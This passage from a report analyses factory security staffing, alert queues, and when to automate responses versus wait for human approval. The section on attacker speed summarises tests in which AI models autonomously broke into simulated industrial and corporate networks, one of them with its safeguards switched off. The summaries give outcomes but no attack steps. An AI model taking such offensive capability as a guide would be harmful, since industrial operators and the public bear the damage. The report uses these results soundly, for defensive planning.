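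Kaspersky's software therefore closed a much smaller share of alerts than the example plant's software would have to. The company presumably has far more analysts, though it doesn't say how many. It also distinguishes false alarms caused by a faulty detection rule from those where the rule worked but the activity was legitimate. A better rule would remove the first kind but not the second, which includes the technician with a laptop.

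Data on staffing are patchier. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) found that fully staffed security operations centres most often have two to ten people, and that 79% of centres operate day and night. Filling one seat around the clock takes 4.2 people, so even a team of ten can keep only two on duty at a time. These centres serve all kinds of organisations, and many don't watch factory equipment. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), only 16% of 444 respondents said their centre covered all their at-risk smart and industrial devices, while 29% said it covered some.

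Industrial organisations do better. In Christopher's survey of 330 industrial security professionals, 57% reported either a joint centre for IT and OT or a separate one for OT, but only 20% reported full detection coverage at Level 3 of the Purdue model, and 10% at Level 2. A plant that monitors little of its factory floor will get few alerts from it, and the workload will rise as coverage improves.

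No public figures from 2025 or 2026 seem to give both the number of alerts in a factory and the number of analysts who handle them. The rate of one alert per 100 devices is therefore an assumption, and a real plant should count its own alerts. If the true rate were one per 1,000, the three analysts could judge every alert individually in five hours.

According to Infosecurity Magazine, a third of respondents to the 2026 SANS industrial survey were deploying AI or automation to cope with possible staff shortages, and the most common investment was real-time detection of threats and anomalies. Some organisations may be adding to their staff's work this way, because more detection without better grouping of alerts gives the same people more to read.

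### How long a case waits

Even when a team has enough hours in the day to handle every case, some cases wait if several arrive together. Suppose cases arrive at random times and one analyst handles them in order of arrival. Handling times average 15 minutes and follow an exponential distribution, so many are short and a few are very long.

Let *u* be the share of her time she is busy and *W* the average wait before she starts on a case. A new case waits for the cases ahead of it, each of which needs another 15 minutes on average. The number ahead equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time a case spends with the team, *W* + 15. Since the arrival rate multiplied by 15 minutes is just *u*,

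*W* = *u* × (*W* + 15), so *W* = 15 × *u* / (1 − *u*).

| Share of time busy | Cases an hour | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 5 minutes |
| 50% | 2 | 15 minutes |
| 80% | 3.2 | 60 minutes |
| 95% | 3.8 | 285 minutes |

Raising an analyst's workload from 80% to 95% of her shift adds just over half a case an hour, but makes the wait nearly five times as long. A manager who saw an analyst busy for only a quarter of her shift might want to give her other work. If she couldn't drop that work at once, cases would wait longer than the current five minutes.

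If three analysts on duty together share a queue and each is busy 80% of the time, the average wait under the same assumptions is about 16 minutes instead of 60. The wait falls to five minutes when each is busy 62% of the time. So in the plant's 18 usable hours, analysts can handle about 11 hours of casework and still pick up cases promptly. But the plant can only have three analysts on duty together if it leaves the nights uncovered.

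Putting urgent cases first helps even more. Suppose one in ten cases is urgent for the single analyst who is busy 80% of the time. If urgent cases go to the front of the queue, they wait about 13 minutes and the others wait about 65. If she also interrupts her current case for them, urgent cases wait just over a minute. Software has to do this sorting, because an analyst who read every case to find the urgent ones would use up much of the time she was trying to save.

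In the example plant, gaps in coverage delay cases more than the queue does. One analyst on duty around the clock would spend 21% of her time on twenty grouped cases spread evenly over 24 hours, and a case would wait about four minutes on average. If nobody is on duty for eight hours at night, a case that arrives during those hours waits an average of four hours before the morning shift starts.

Cases also come in bursts, because an attack or a bad update sets off many alerts at once, so actual waits would be longer than the formula gives. Kaspersky took an average of 42 minutes to detect and report a high-severity incident in 2025, and 31 minutes for a low-severity one. These times include the investigation and any queue, and they come from a professional service that operates around the clock. After the report, the customer still has to approve the recommended response.

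### Robots and fan-out

Researchers who study how people supervise robots have a formula for how many machines one person can manage. It uses two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps performing well without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to deal with it when it does need attention. *Human-Robot Interaction using VAHR* (2023) defines a robot's attention demand as the fraction of the person's time it takes up. One divided by that fraction is the fan-out, which gives the formula associated with the researchers Olsen and Goodrich:

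fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1.

If a robot can work alone for 30 minutes and then needs five minutes of help, one supervisor can handle seven robots, a fan-out of seven. The supervisor helps one robot while the other six work.

Measured values can be much lower. In the simulated search-and-rescue task in *Plan or not* (2014), the fan-out was 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that could not. The robot that could plan therefore needed about 43% of a person's attention, and the other needed about 60%. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes an earlier study of simulated search robots in which the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight. It also cites experiments in which user interface design strongly affected how many robots a person could control.

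The formula also works for the example plant, within limits. Each device raises an alert once every 100 days, and an analyst has 600 usable hours in that time. Dividing those hours by the quarter-hour each alert takes and adding one gives a fan-out of 2,401 devices. Three analysts could supervise about 7,200 of the plant's 20,000 devices, or 36%, which matches the earlier finding that software must close 64% of alerts.

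For security, fan-out is another way to express the average workload. Fan-out assumes that machines need help at different times, but an intruder who has stolen one password may use it on 12 laptops within a minute. If an analyst spends 15 minutes on each laptop, she reaches the last one after two and three-quarter hours. A neglected robot usually just gets less done while it waits, but an intruder uses the time to reach more machines. Interaction time may change as well, because an analyst who keeps switching between half-finished cases has to remember where she was in each.

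The swarm study found some tasks with no limit like the eight-robot one, where performance did not level off as the number of robots grew. Something similar happens in security when one decision covers many devices, such as when an administrator approves a new network policy for 400 scanners.

### Alarm limits for operators

Factories have faced a version of this problem for decades, because control systems can raise far more alarms than an operator can answer. Two documents set widely used limits on alarms. ISA-18.2 is an American standard for process industries such as chemicals and oil refining. EEMUA 191 is a guide from a British association of companies that use industrial equipment. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, plants often copy their targets from one of these or from the related international standard, IEC 62682.

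The table shows the limits from *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from the IChemE Safety Centre, a British-based safety body for the process industries.

| Measure | ISA-18.2 | EEMUA 191 |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator in ten minutes | About 1 | About 1 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 | 20 |
| Alarms still active after about a day | Fewer than 5 | Fewer than 10 |
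| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | None listed |

An alarm flood starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five.

The EEMUA and ISA documents agree on the average alarm rate but seem to differ on the peak. The IChemE Safety Centre treats EEMUA's figure of 20 as the edge of poor performance and ISA's figure of 10 as the target, so the difference may be smaller than it looks. The equipment maker ABB quotes a stricter EEMUA 191 limit of fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset. The IChemE Safety Centre worked from the third edition of EEMUA 191. The current edition is the fourth, *Alarm Systems* (2024), so a plant should check it before adopting any of these numbers.

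The average of one alarm in ten minutes is justified because, according to the IChemE Safety Centre, an operator needs about ten minutes to assess the situation, correct it and see the reading return to normal before she is ready for another.

Security alerts usually take longer to handle than operators' alarms. An alarm, as these documents define it, indicates a problem that requires the operator to act, whereas a security analyst usually has to investigate before she knows whether there is a problem. The example plant's 200 alerts a day come to 1.4 every ten minutes for the whole team. That rate is close to acceptable by the operators' standard, but it brings 21 minutes of work every ten minutes. A limit on security alerts should therefore account for handling time as well as the number of alerts.

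The guidance applies more directly to reducing a high alarm rate. It recommends starting with "bad actors", the alarms that repeat often and for no good reason. The ten most frequent alarms should make up less than 1% of the total, and the guidance rates anything over 5% as poor. If one badly configured camera causes 30 of the example plant's 200 alerts, fixing it saves seven and a half hours a day.

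An oven operator who already gets an alarm every ten minutes has no spare time to approve security actions. An attack that changes the oven's settings could set off a flood of alarms, and the security software would then request her approval when she was least able to think about it. The request should go to someone else, such as the control engineer on call.

### Does full review make security worse?

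A team that can review only some of its alerts has to decide what happens to the rest. In *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026) modeled this choice mathematically. They conclude that reviewing every alert is not the best policy, because analysts sometimes dismiss real attacks.

The model has three detectors, one each for the network, the computers and the OT equipment. Each wrongly flags 5% of harmless events. Since an alert from any detector is enough, together they flag 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%, of harmless events, along with 98.4% of attacks. Analysts review a share *r* of the alerts. They confirm 90% of the real attacks they see and wrongly confirm 5% of the false alarms. Software acts immediately on every alert that they don't review. This gives

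share of attacks acted on = 0.984 × (0.90*r* + 1 − *r*)

share of harmless events acted on = 0.143 × (0.05*r* + 1 − *r*).

| Share of alerts reviewed | Attacks acted on | Harmless events acted on |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.971 | 0.126 |
| 25% | 0.959 | 0.109 |
| 100% | 0.885 | 0.007 |

Full review lowers detection by almost nine percentage points but cuts mistaken actions by a factor of nearly 20. Aljumaily and colleagues infer that the best policy is somewhere between no review and full review.

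The formulas don't support that inference. Both are linear, so reviewing each additional alert reduces detection by the same amount and prevents the same number of mistaken actions. If a plant assigns a fixed cost to each missed attack and each mistaken action, the total cost in the model is also linear. It is therefore lowest when the team reviews either every alert or none, unless the cost is the same whatever share they review.

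Whether full review or no review is better depends on how bad a missed attack is for the plant compared with a mistaken action. For 10,000 events, of which 2% are attacks, as in the paper, full review misses about 20 more attacks than no review but prevents about 1,330 mistaken actions. Full review is therefore better unless a missed attack is more than about 67 times as bad as a mistaken action. A missed attack could easily be that much worse than mistakenly blocking a spare camera, but a plant might judge differently if the mistaken action stops the paint oven.

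Partial review could be best in a richer model, for example if analysts became less accurate as they reviewed more alerts. Aljumaily and colleagues mention this possibility, but their model keeps accuracy constant.

The result also depends on the model's assumption that software acts on unreviewed alerts and always succeeds. The example plant's software closes those alerts instead. If the alerts it closes are a random selection, the share of attacks acted on becomes 0.984 × 0.90*r*. Detection is then 11% when analysts review 12% of alerts, 32% when they review 36%, and 88.5% when they review everything. More review therefore improves detection, which reverses the paper's conclusion.

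Software may act on the remaining alerts and still fail. In the Málaga tests, the attacker undid the system's firewall changes as fast as the system made them. Full review detects more attacks than no review if automatic actions succeed less than 90% of the time and the actions that analysts confirm always succeed. The researchers acknowledge that unreliable automatic responses would favour more human review.

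The model also picks alerts for review at random. Aljumaily and colleagues expect better results if analysts start with the highest-priority alerts. That makes sense in a plant that closes the alerts analysts don't review. But if software acts on those alerts, analysts would do more good by checking the doubtful ones, because the software is most likely to handle high-scoring alerts correctly.

The researchers acknowledge that all the detector data are invented, and they have not tested the model on real alerts. They also assume that the three detectors fail independently, although an intruder who can fool one may well fool another. The model is still useful for seeing which assumptions matter, but a plant should not base its staffing levels on the results.

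### When attacks are rare

The 2% figure is the base rate, the share of all examined events that are real attacks. It has a large effect on precision, the share of actions that concern real attacks, and so on how trustworthy the actions are. The table applies the model's results to a million events at two base rates.

| Base rate | Alerts reviewed | Attacks acted on | Harmless events acted on | Precision |
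|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12% | 19,420 | 123,480 | 14% |
| 2% | 100% | 17,700 | 6,860 | 72% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 12% | 97 | about 126,000 | 0.08% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 89 | about 7,000 | about 1% |

Detector accuracy and analyst accuracy are the same in all four rows. At the lower base rate, there are so many harmless events that even a small error rate produces far more mistakes than there are attacks. Full review still leaves about 80 mistaken actions for every correct one.

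The lower base rate is probably closer to what a detector faces. Kaspersky received about 15,000 events a day from each computer it monitored. If one in 10,000 of those belonged to an attack, every computer would produce one or two attack events a day. A base rate of 2% could be realistic after other software has discarded most of the harmless events. A plant therefore learns little from a vendor's claim that a detector is "95% accurate" unless it also knows what the detector was tested on.

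At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, half of the actions would be correct only if no more than about one harmless event in 11,000 led to an action. In the model, full review leads to action on harmless events about 80 times as often. Closer analysis of the same network data may not reduce the rate that far. An analyst can get new evidence by phoning the shift supervisor, and software can get it by checking the maintenance calendar.

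### Which work has to be automated

The example plant's three analysts have 18 hours a day between them to judge 200 alerts, so software has to sort and group the alerts. If the groups are poor, or if the plant grows to 100,000 devices, software also has to close many alerts and cases that nobody has read. People can still check samples of these. With good grouping, the analysts have 13 spare hours a day, and checking ten randomly chosen closed alerts would take 2.5 hours.

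Workload is a much weaker reason to automate responses on production equipment. If the plant's alerts led to incidents at the same rate as Kaspersky's, about one for every 19 alerts, there would be ten or eleven incidents a day. If one in ten called for isolating a PLC or interrupting a line, people would face about one such decision a day, and an analyst could spend half an hour on it with a control engineer. At 100,000 devices there would be about five a day, which would take her two and a half hours. The proportions in a factory may be quite different, but there would have to be many times more production decisions before three analysts ran out of time.

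A small team could run out of time during a large attack, when 30 machines might each need a decision within the same hour. At half an hour per decision, that is 15 hours of work. The plant can reduce this work by preparing a single decision for a whole zone, such as disconnecting the welding cell from the rest of the network while the robots finish their current parts. The shift supervisor and the control engineer then have one decision to make for that zone, provided that someone can reach them.

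## What waiting for a person costs, and what a mistaken automatic action costs

Phoning the shift supervisor takes time, and an attacker may use that time to do damage. Letting the security system act without the call avoids the delay but risks stopping the line when there is no attack. Plant managers can compare the two by putting rough figures on both, and the result differs between machines.

### The break-even rule

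Let *p* be the probability that an alert concerns a real attack. Let *C* be the cost of acting on a false alarm. Let *L* be the extra loss from waiting for a person during a real attack, after subtracting whatever the defensive action itself costs. If the software acts at once, the expected cost of a mistake is (1 − *p*) × *C*. If it waits and the person then decides correctly, the expected cost of the delay is *p* × *L*. Acting at once is cheaper when

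*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

The costs in these two examples are assumed. Isolating an office laptop by mistake costs $200 in lost work, while leaving an intruder on it until someone responds costs $20,000, so automatic isolation costs less on average than waiting when the chance of a real intrusion is above 200 / 20,200, or about 1%. Isolating the PLC that runs the paint line costs $100,000 in scrapped parts and lost production if the alarm is false, and waiting costs $300,000 if it is real, so the threshold is 100,000 / 400,000, or 25%.

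A detector with the 14% precision calculated earlier falls between the two thresholds. For 100 alerts of each kind, the expected costs are:

| Device | Acting at once | Waiting for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Office laptop | 86 × $200 = $17,200 | 14 × $20,000 = $280,000 |
| Paint line PLC | 86 × $100,000 = $8.6 million | 14 × $300,000 = $4.2 million |

The plant should let the software isolate the laptops on its own but require a person's approval before it isolates the PLC, even though the detector is equally accurate in both cases.

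The rule covers only financial costs. If isolating the oven's PLC could let solvent vapour build up, the plant should exclude that action however likely an attack is, and apply the rule only to safe actions.

*L* also depends on how long the wait is. Suppose the $300,000 is based on a half-hour wait, with damage growing by $10,000 a minute.

| Wait for a person | *L* | Threshold for isolating the PLC |
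|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $50,000 | 67% |
| 30 minutes | $300,000 | 25% |
| 4 hours | $2.4 million | 4% |

With the same 14% detector, the plant should wait for the engineer in the afternoon and act without her at night, when a case waits four hours on average. If the plant paid someone to be on call, waiting would be the cheaper choice at night too.

Some losses that grow with time are easy to overlook. An opinion article, Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running*, describes a manufacturer whose machines all work but whose customers won't accept the goods, because an intruder may have altered the production or inspection records. If the example plant makes 300 suspension arms an hour at $40 each, a four-hour wait puts 1,200 arms worth $48,000 in doubt. The plant could hardly ship them without checking them, because suspension arms hold a car's wheels on.

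### Poor reviewers and deliberate provocation

So far the person who answers has always made the right decision. If she sometimes dismisses a real attack, waiting costs more than the delay. Let *m* be the share of real attacks she dismisses, *f* the share of false alarms she wrongly acts on, and *M* the loss if nobody stops the attack. Acting at once now pays when

*p* × [(1 − *m*) × *L* + *m* × *M*] > (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*) × *C*.

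The left side covers the attacks she catches late and those she misses. The right side covers the false alarms she would have rejected.

Aljumaily and colleagues assumed that analysts miss 10% of real attacks and wrongly confirm 5% of false alarms. If an unstopped attack on the paint line costs $2 million, these error rates lower the PLC threshold from 25% to about 17%. At 14% precision, asking a person is still slightly better. But if the reviewer misses half of the real attacks, perhaps because she is approving requests at the end of a long shift, the threshold falls to about 8% and the plant would do better to let the software act. The case for human approval depends on the reviewer's miss rate, which few plants are likely to have measured.

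Unreliable software, by contrast, raises the threshold. If isolating the PLC stops only half of attacks, acting at once prevents only half of *L*, and the threshold rises from 25% to 40%.

An attacker can also trigger the automatic response on purpose. Suppose the software isolates the PLC whenever an alert scores above some level, and four in ten such alerts concern attacks that isolation would stop. That 40% is well above the threshold. An intruder who wants to stop the paint line then sets off ten more alerts for every ten ordinary ones. Now only four in 20 alerts, or 20%, concern attacks that isolation would stop, which is below the threshold. The intruder is real, so an analyst might well record all ten extra alerts as correct detections, but each isolation costs the plant $100,000 and stops the paint line, as the intruder wanted.

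Requiring a higher score before the system acts doesn't help much against someone who is trying to look suspicious. Caps and expiry times on automatic actions limit how often this works. The plant can also choose automatic actions that nobody would gain much by triggering, such as blocking a new outside address that no machine uses, rather than stopping a conveyor.

### How fast an attacker can move

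Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consulting and security firm, published tests of AI models against industrial equipment on 6 October 2026. According to *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), from the Greek technology site InfoCom, the firm used an isolated laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, that imitated a factory with equipment from several manufacturers. The laboratory had separate office, intermediate and production zones, with PLCs, operator screens, a motor and a robotic arm. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* reports hundreds of connected devices.

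The testers told the models which parts of the network they could work in and gave them no engineering documents or program code. The models met the objective in all eight scenarios. Help Net Security reports that one model took little more than 16 minutes to break through the network's outer defences, reach the control zone and start acting there. In another test, a model found the robotic arm and moved it within minutes.

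Sixteen minutes is shorter than the half-hour on which the $300,000 figure is based, but it doesn't rule out human approval. In a staffed plant whose tools sort alerts well, an urgent case can reach an analyst in about a minute. She would have time to disconnect the welding cell if the first alert came at the perimeter and she already knew what the cell could do without. At night, if the supervisor took ten minutes to answer and another five to walk to the machine, the same attack would probably be over before anyone could stop it.

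The laboratory's defences also gained some time. InfoCom reports that firewalls, network zones and security software slowed or blocked some of the models' actions, and that a local-control setting prevented a remote motor start in one run. But Help Net Security reports that the models often found another way.

The evidence has several weaknesses. Booz Allen chose both the objectives and the laboratory, did not name the models, and called its results preliminary. Other researchers would need to repeat the tests to show how widely the results apply, as Eurasia Review points out. People approved every exploit and every action that could have a physical effect. An attacker would not stop to ask permission, so a real attack could take less than 16 minutes, but the approvers may also have kept the models from wasting time or breaking something. Neither InfoCom nor Help Net Security gives the time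 spent waiting for approval or the times for the slower runs.

Booz Allen also has a commercial interest here. Its *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations* advertises managed security monitoring alongside the Chantilly laboratory. The firm's products include software for autonomous remediation, according to Help Net Security's *Booz Allen’s Vellox brings AI vs. AI defense to protect critical infrastructure* (2026). The same article gives the firm's estimate that intruders in 2025 took under 30 minutes on average to get from first access to a position from which they could move into other systems. The firm's commercial interest is a reason to want independent confirmation of the 16-minute figure, though it doesn't make the tests wrong.

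A British test gave much longer times. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had OpenAI models attack Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong protections. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra reached the goal in every completed run, with median times of 15.4 and 42.6 hours. The older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a network fault gave them a better starting position than intended. The network had no factory equipment and no person or AI responding to intrusions.

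The two tests had different goals, so the ratio between 16 minutes and 15 hours means little. But they suggest that the time available to respond depends heavily on how well the plant has protected the route to its equipment. If an intruder needs 15 hours and sets off an alert in the first hour, the alert can wait for the morning shift and still leave time to investigate.

### Faster investigation

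A plant can also shorten the wait by automating the investigation and leaving the decision to a person. There is some evidence that AI can speed up the investigation. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) describes entering an AI agent in a 48-hour industrial security contest with more than 1,000 teams. The puzzles involved tasks such as reading event logs, analysing recorded network traffic and examining malicious programs.

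The agent reached 10,000 points after 5.42 hours. Its rate of 1,846 points an hour was 37% above the average of the five teams that finished ahead of it, but one team that started slowly lowers that average considerably. The fastest human team reached 10,000 points only about ten minutes after the agent, so the agent was about 3% faster. The researchers stopped the agent halfway through the contest, and it finished sixth with 32 of 34 puzzles solved.

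The agent also had help from people, who fetched the puzzles, submitted the answers and gave small hints, and it used every official hint available. The points in the comparison leave out the penalties for those hints. The researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the agent. A contest puzzle also has a known answer, whereas an analyst looking at the engineering laptop doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

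Even so, small time savings are valuable when damage grows by the minute. If software collects the logs and drafts the case in two minutes instead of 20, the plant saves 18 minutes, or $180,000 in the PLC example, and a person still makes the decision. The saving disappears if that person doesn't trust the software's work and repeats the investigation.

### A deadline set by the process

The speed of the equipment matters as well as the speed of the attacker. Abbas, Wang and Xu (2026), in *RISK*, studied what happens in the equipment after an alarm. A correct recovery procedure can still fail if it starts too late, because valves take time to close and robots take time to slow down. The researchers call a process "too late to recover" when the documented procedure can no longer bring it back to a safe state.

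In the researchers' water tank example, the level normally stands at 80, an alarm sounds at 90 and the tank overflows above 100. The inlet valve takes about three seconds to close, and during the attack the level rises at about 1.5 units a second. The level therefore rises another 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 units after someone gives the right command, so recovery has to begin by 95.5. In this case it begins at 96, so the level peaks at 100.5 and the tank overflows, even though the alarm worked and the response was correct.

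At that rate, the level goes from 90 to 95.5 in under four seconds, too fast for any human approval to arrive in time. To give a person ten minutes, the plant would have to limit the rise to about one unit a minute, a ninetieth of the rate in the attack. Some processes are naturally that slow or can be made so. The paint oven would take more than 22 minutes to go from 175°C to its 220°C limit if its temperature rise were capped at 2°C a minute.

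Recovery can also cause a different hazard. In the chemical example, operators cool an overheating reactor and send its gases to a scrubber, which neutralises them. This is normally the right procedure, but if the attacker has already pushed the reactor too far beyond its normal operating range, the scrubber can't neutralise all the extra gas, and continuing risks releasing some of it untreated.

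RISK, the researchers' auditing tool, looks for such situations automatically. It builds a model from a plant's control programs, alarm rules, recovery procedures and past data, then uses a language model to propose attacks and tries them on a software copy of the controller. The researchers confirmed the results on three test systems with real PLCs: a miniature factory, a simulated chemical process and a simulated water-treatment process.

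| Test system | Scenarios | Too late to recover | After improvements | Median time left at detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miniature factory | 188 | 137 | 38 | 5 seconds |
| Chemical process | 171 | 132 | 39 | 18 seconds |
| Water treatment | 158 | 123 | 34 | 7 seconds |
| Total | 517 | 392 (76%) | 111 (21%) | |

RISK searches specifically for unrecoverable attacks, so the 76% is not an estimate of their share of all attacks on factories. Two existing attack-generating tools that don't search for unrecoverable attacks produced them in 7% and 8% of their scenarios.

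Margins of a few seconds are a weaker argument for automatic response than they first appear, because the study already included automatic response. Software carried out the recovery steps, and Abbas and colleagues assumed that the attacker lost remote access as soon as the alarm sounded. That is about as good as automatic isolation could be, and it still came too late in 392 scenarios. In the break-even rule, *L* was close to zero in those cases, because even a prompt response after the alarm would not have prevented the loss.

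Changing the process and its alarms removed 281 of the 392 failures. The improvements in the table were earlier alarms, limits on how fast equipment could change, and additional recovery steps. Adding a specialised attack detector to the original systems helped much less. One detector caught 28% of the 392 attacks in time, and the other caught 20%.

The researchers acknowledge that setting alarms to sound earlier can also produce more false alarms. The water controller normally makes corrections when the level is between 82 and 85. An alarm at 85 would give software seven seconds to act instead of under four, but it might also sound during ordinary operation. The plant would then incur *C* more often in exchange for a better chance of avoiding *L*.

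Abbas and colleagues also examined a steam boiler at a working fertilizer plant, offline, using its control program, recovery guidelines and 12 days of data. In the simulated attack, the recovery procedure started immediately after the alarm but could not restore the water level in time, so the boiler's protection system shut it down. The plant would have lost production, but the protection system would have prevented anything worse. The plant's engineers confirmed the problem and changed their guidance to call for earlier intervention and a check that the valves respond.

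The three test systems had no independent safety system like the boiler's. With one, some of their failures might have ended in a shutdown rather than an accident. The study also had no human operators, who might have improvised, though it's hard to see what they could have done with five seconds left. For a process like the water tank, the fast response belongs in the controller or a separate safety system, which can act on the water level without determining whether an attacker, a faulty sensor or a stuck valve is responsible.

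### Attacks that raise no alert

The break-even rule applies only to attacks that the plant detects. Christopher's survey showed that few industrial organisations have full detection coverage at the level of the operators' screens. InfoCom reports that the models in the Booz Allen tests became harder to notice when they used ordinary industrial commands and connections that the equipment already trusted. If operators at the paint line first notice a problem when they find soft paint on the finished arms, response software that can act within a second has done nothing for hours.

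Under the assumed PLC figures, an undetected attack costs $2 million, and one that a person stops after a delay costs $300,000. Suppose an immediate automatic response would reduce that $300,000 to zero. If the plant detects 20% of attacks, automating the response saves an average of 0.2 × $300,000 = $60,000 per attack. Doubling detection to 40% and leaving the response to people saves an average of 0.2 × $1.7 million = $340,000 per attack.

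These are savings before costs. Better detection usually brings more false alarms and more work for the three analysts, and monitoring equipment is expensive. Still, for a plant that monitors little of its factory floor, response software would be the better purchase only if it were very cheap or monitoring were very expensive.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The best-known mistake by automatic security software came from a faulty update, not from a wrong judgement about an attack. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent its customers an update to the data its software uses to recognise threats. The update crashed millions of Windows computers around the world, and many of them crashed again each time they restarted. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments.

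CrowdStrike quickly withdrew the update, which protected the machines that had not yet received it. But the withdrawal did not fix many of the machines that had already crashed, and technicians often had to repair these one at a time. Because an action that is easy for the supplier to reverse can be very hard to undo on the device, the example plant should judge reversibility by what it takes to restore the device. A network block is easy to reverse if someone can lift it at the switch, but a change to the software on 400 scanners may not be.

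The case also shows that working out *C* one device at a time can underestimate the cost of isolating many devices at once. If isolating one laptop by mistake costs $200, this method gives $60,000 for 300 laptops. But if the 300 include the planners' machines, the dispatch office and the analysts' own computers, the plant may stop, and the people who would fix the problem can't log in. Kephart and Chess's warning about magnified mistakes applies here too.

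Customers could do little to prevent this. They could delay new versions of the CrowdStrike program, but this kind of update went to everyone at once. CrowdStrike later said it would release such updates in stages and give customers more control over them.

The outage shows how large *C* can become when a trusted program changes many machines without first testing the change on a few of them. It is little evidence of how often an AI system would misjudge an attack, since no AI made a judgement and nobody was responding to an attack. It also doesn't show the benefit of such rapid updates, which presumably stopped some intrusions, though nobody can add up the losses they prevented.

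### The Jaguar Land Rover shutdown of 2025

Human decisions can be just as disruptive as automatic ones. In early September 2025, the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover discovered an intrusion and took its systems offline to contain it. Production stopped for weeks, and the company restarted its factories in stages during October. Suppliers lost orders during the shutdown, and some had to cut their workers' hours.

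A plant like the one in the example, which makes suspension arms, would have been among those suppliers. Even with perfect security, it could have been left without customers. A carmaker that estimates *C* only from its own accounts will leave out these losses, whether a person or a program orders the shutdown.

An automatic response would not necessarily have reduced the losses. A program might have isolated a few machines early and spared the rest, but it might also have missed the intruder, as detectors often do, or isolated the same systems sooner and on weaker evidence. The length of the stoppage doesn't show how much of the loss came from the attack and how much from the response. Managers may have had no safe alternative if they didn't know how far the intruder had got, and a shorter shutdown could have ended with the intruder still inside.

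The case is evidence against the common assumption that asking a person keeps the response proportionate. Someone who can't tell which systems an intruder has reached may have to disconnect all of them. A person or software could disconnect fewer systems if the factory had tested its network zones, knew which systems depend on each other and had practised restarting.

### Where better estimates would change the decision

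Public evidence on *C* and *L* in factories is poor. None of the response experiments described earlier counted needless interruptions in a working plant. Incident reports usually describe what an attack did, without estimating what a faster response would have saved. For example, Help Net Security mentions an attack that took a British gas-turbine plant offline for four days in 2026, but estimating *L* would require knowing how many of those days an earlier response would have prevented.

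A plant's operators can estimate *C* fairly well themselves. They know what an hour of lost production costs, and they can isolate a device during a maintenance window to see what stops and how long the restart takes. *L* is harder to estimate because it depends on what a future attacker does. An audit like RISK could supply the physical part of *L*, which is the time after which recovery fails.

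Errors in these estimates matter more for the PLC than for the office laptop. At 14% precision, acting at once pays if *L* is more than about six times *C*. For the laptop, that means an *L* above roughly $1,230. The assumed figure was $20,000, so it could be 16 times too high and the plant should still automate the isolation. For the PLC, *L* would have to exceed about $614,000, which is only twice the assumed figure, and an estimate of the damage from a half-hour delay could easily be wrong by that much.

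The evidence therefore favours automating actions with a low and well-understood *C*, such as isolating ordinary office laptops, blocking outside addresses that no machine needs and confining a supplier's session to the supplier's own equipment. The evidence for automatically isolating a PLC or an operator's screen in the middle of production is much weaker. In those cases, the plant would do better to shorten the wait for a person and slow the process down. If it can do neither at night, it should prepare a smaller action for the software to take, with consequences the production manager has already accepted.

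## Whether human reviewers catch machine errors, and how to test that they do

Shortening the wait for a reviewer helps only if the reviewer then decides well. Under the costs assumed for the paint line's PLC, where 14% of alerts concern real attacks, waiting for a reviewer costs less than automatic isolation as long as the reviewer misses fewer than about 17% of those attacks. The plant therefore needs to know how often its reviewers are wrong, which it can't learn from a log showing that somebody clicked "approve".

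### What a reviewer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They argue that a person can reduce risk only if she meets four conditions.

Suppose one analyst at the example plant had to approve 200 software-proposed isolations in a shift. With six usable hours, she would have 108 seconds for each. The table shows how she could fail every condition.

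| Condition | What it means | How the analyst could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can change what the system does, or the effects | The software isolates each device after a minute unless she objects, and she is still reading the previous case |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the situation and her options | Phoning the shift supervisor would reveal a maintenance visit, but the call takes five minutes |
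| Self-control | She can choose any available action and carry it out | By the fifth hour she is too tired to concentrate and clicks "approve" out of habit |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for other people's interests | Her manager judges her by how fast she clears the queue |

Each condition is a matter of degree. The analyst needs only enough knowledge to make the decision in front of her. Sterz and colleagues also distinguish an option that does nothing, such as a broken stop button, from one that works but is unattractive. An analyst who can protect the oven only by stopping the whole paint line has causal power but will be reluctant to use it.

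On their account, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. If the plant gives the analyst 108 seconds and a misleading summary, it can't fairly blame her for approving a bad isolation. People seem to sense this. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw drones. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to a crash than those who had a meaningful choice. This doesn't show that they would have caught fewer errors, but someone who feels that her decision makes no difference has little reason to investigate.

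### How attention and skill fail

The most familiar failure is automation bias, in which a reviewer accepts the machine's wrong advice instead of looking for information herself. If the software flags a laptop session as unauthorised, she approves the isolation without checking the maintenance calendar. Even when she does look, the recommendation can affect what she finds, because people who have seen an answer tend to notice the evidence that fits it.

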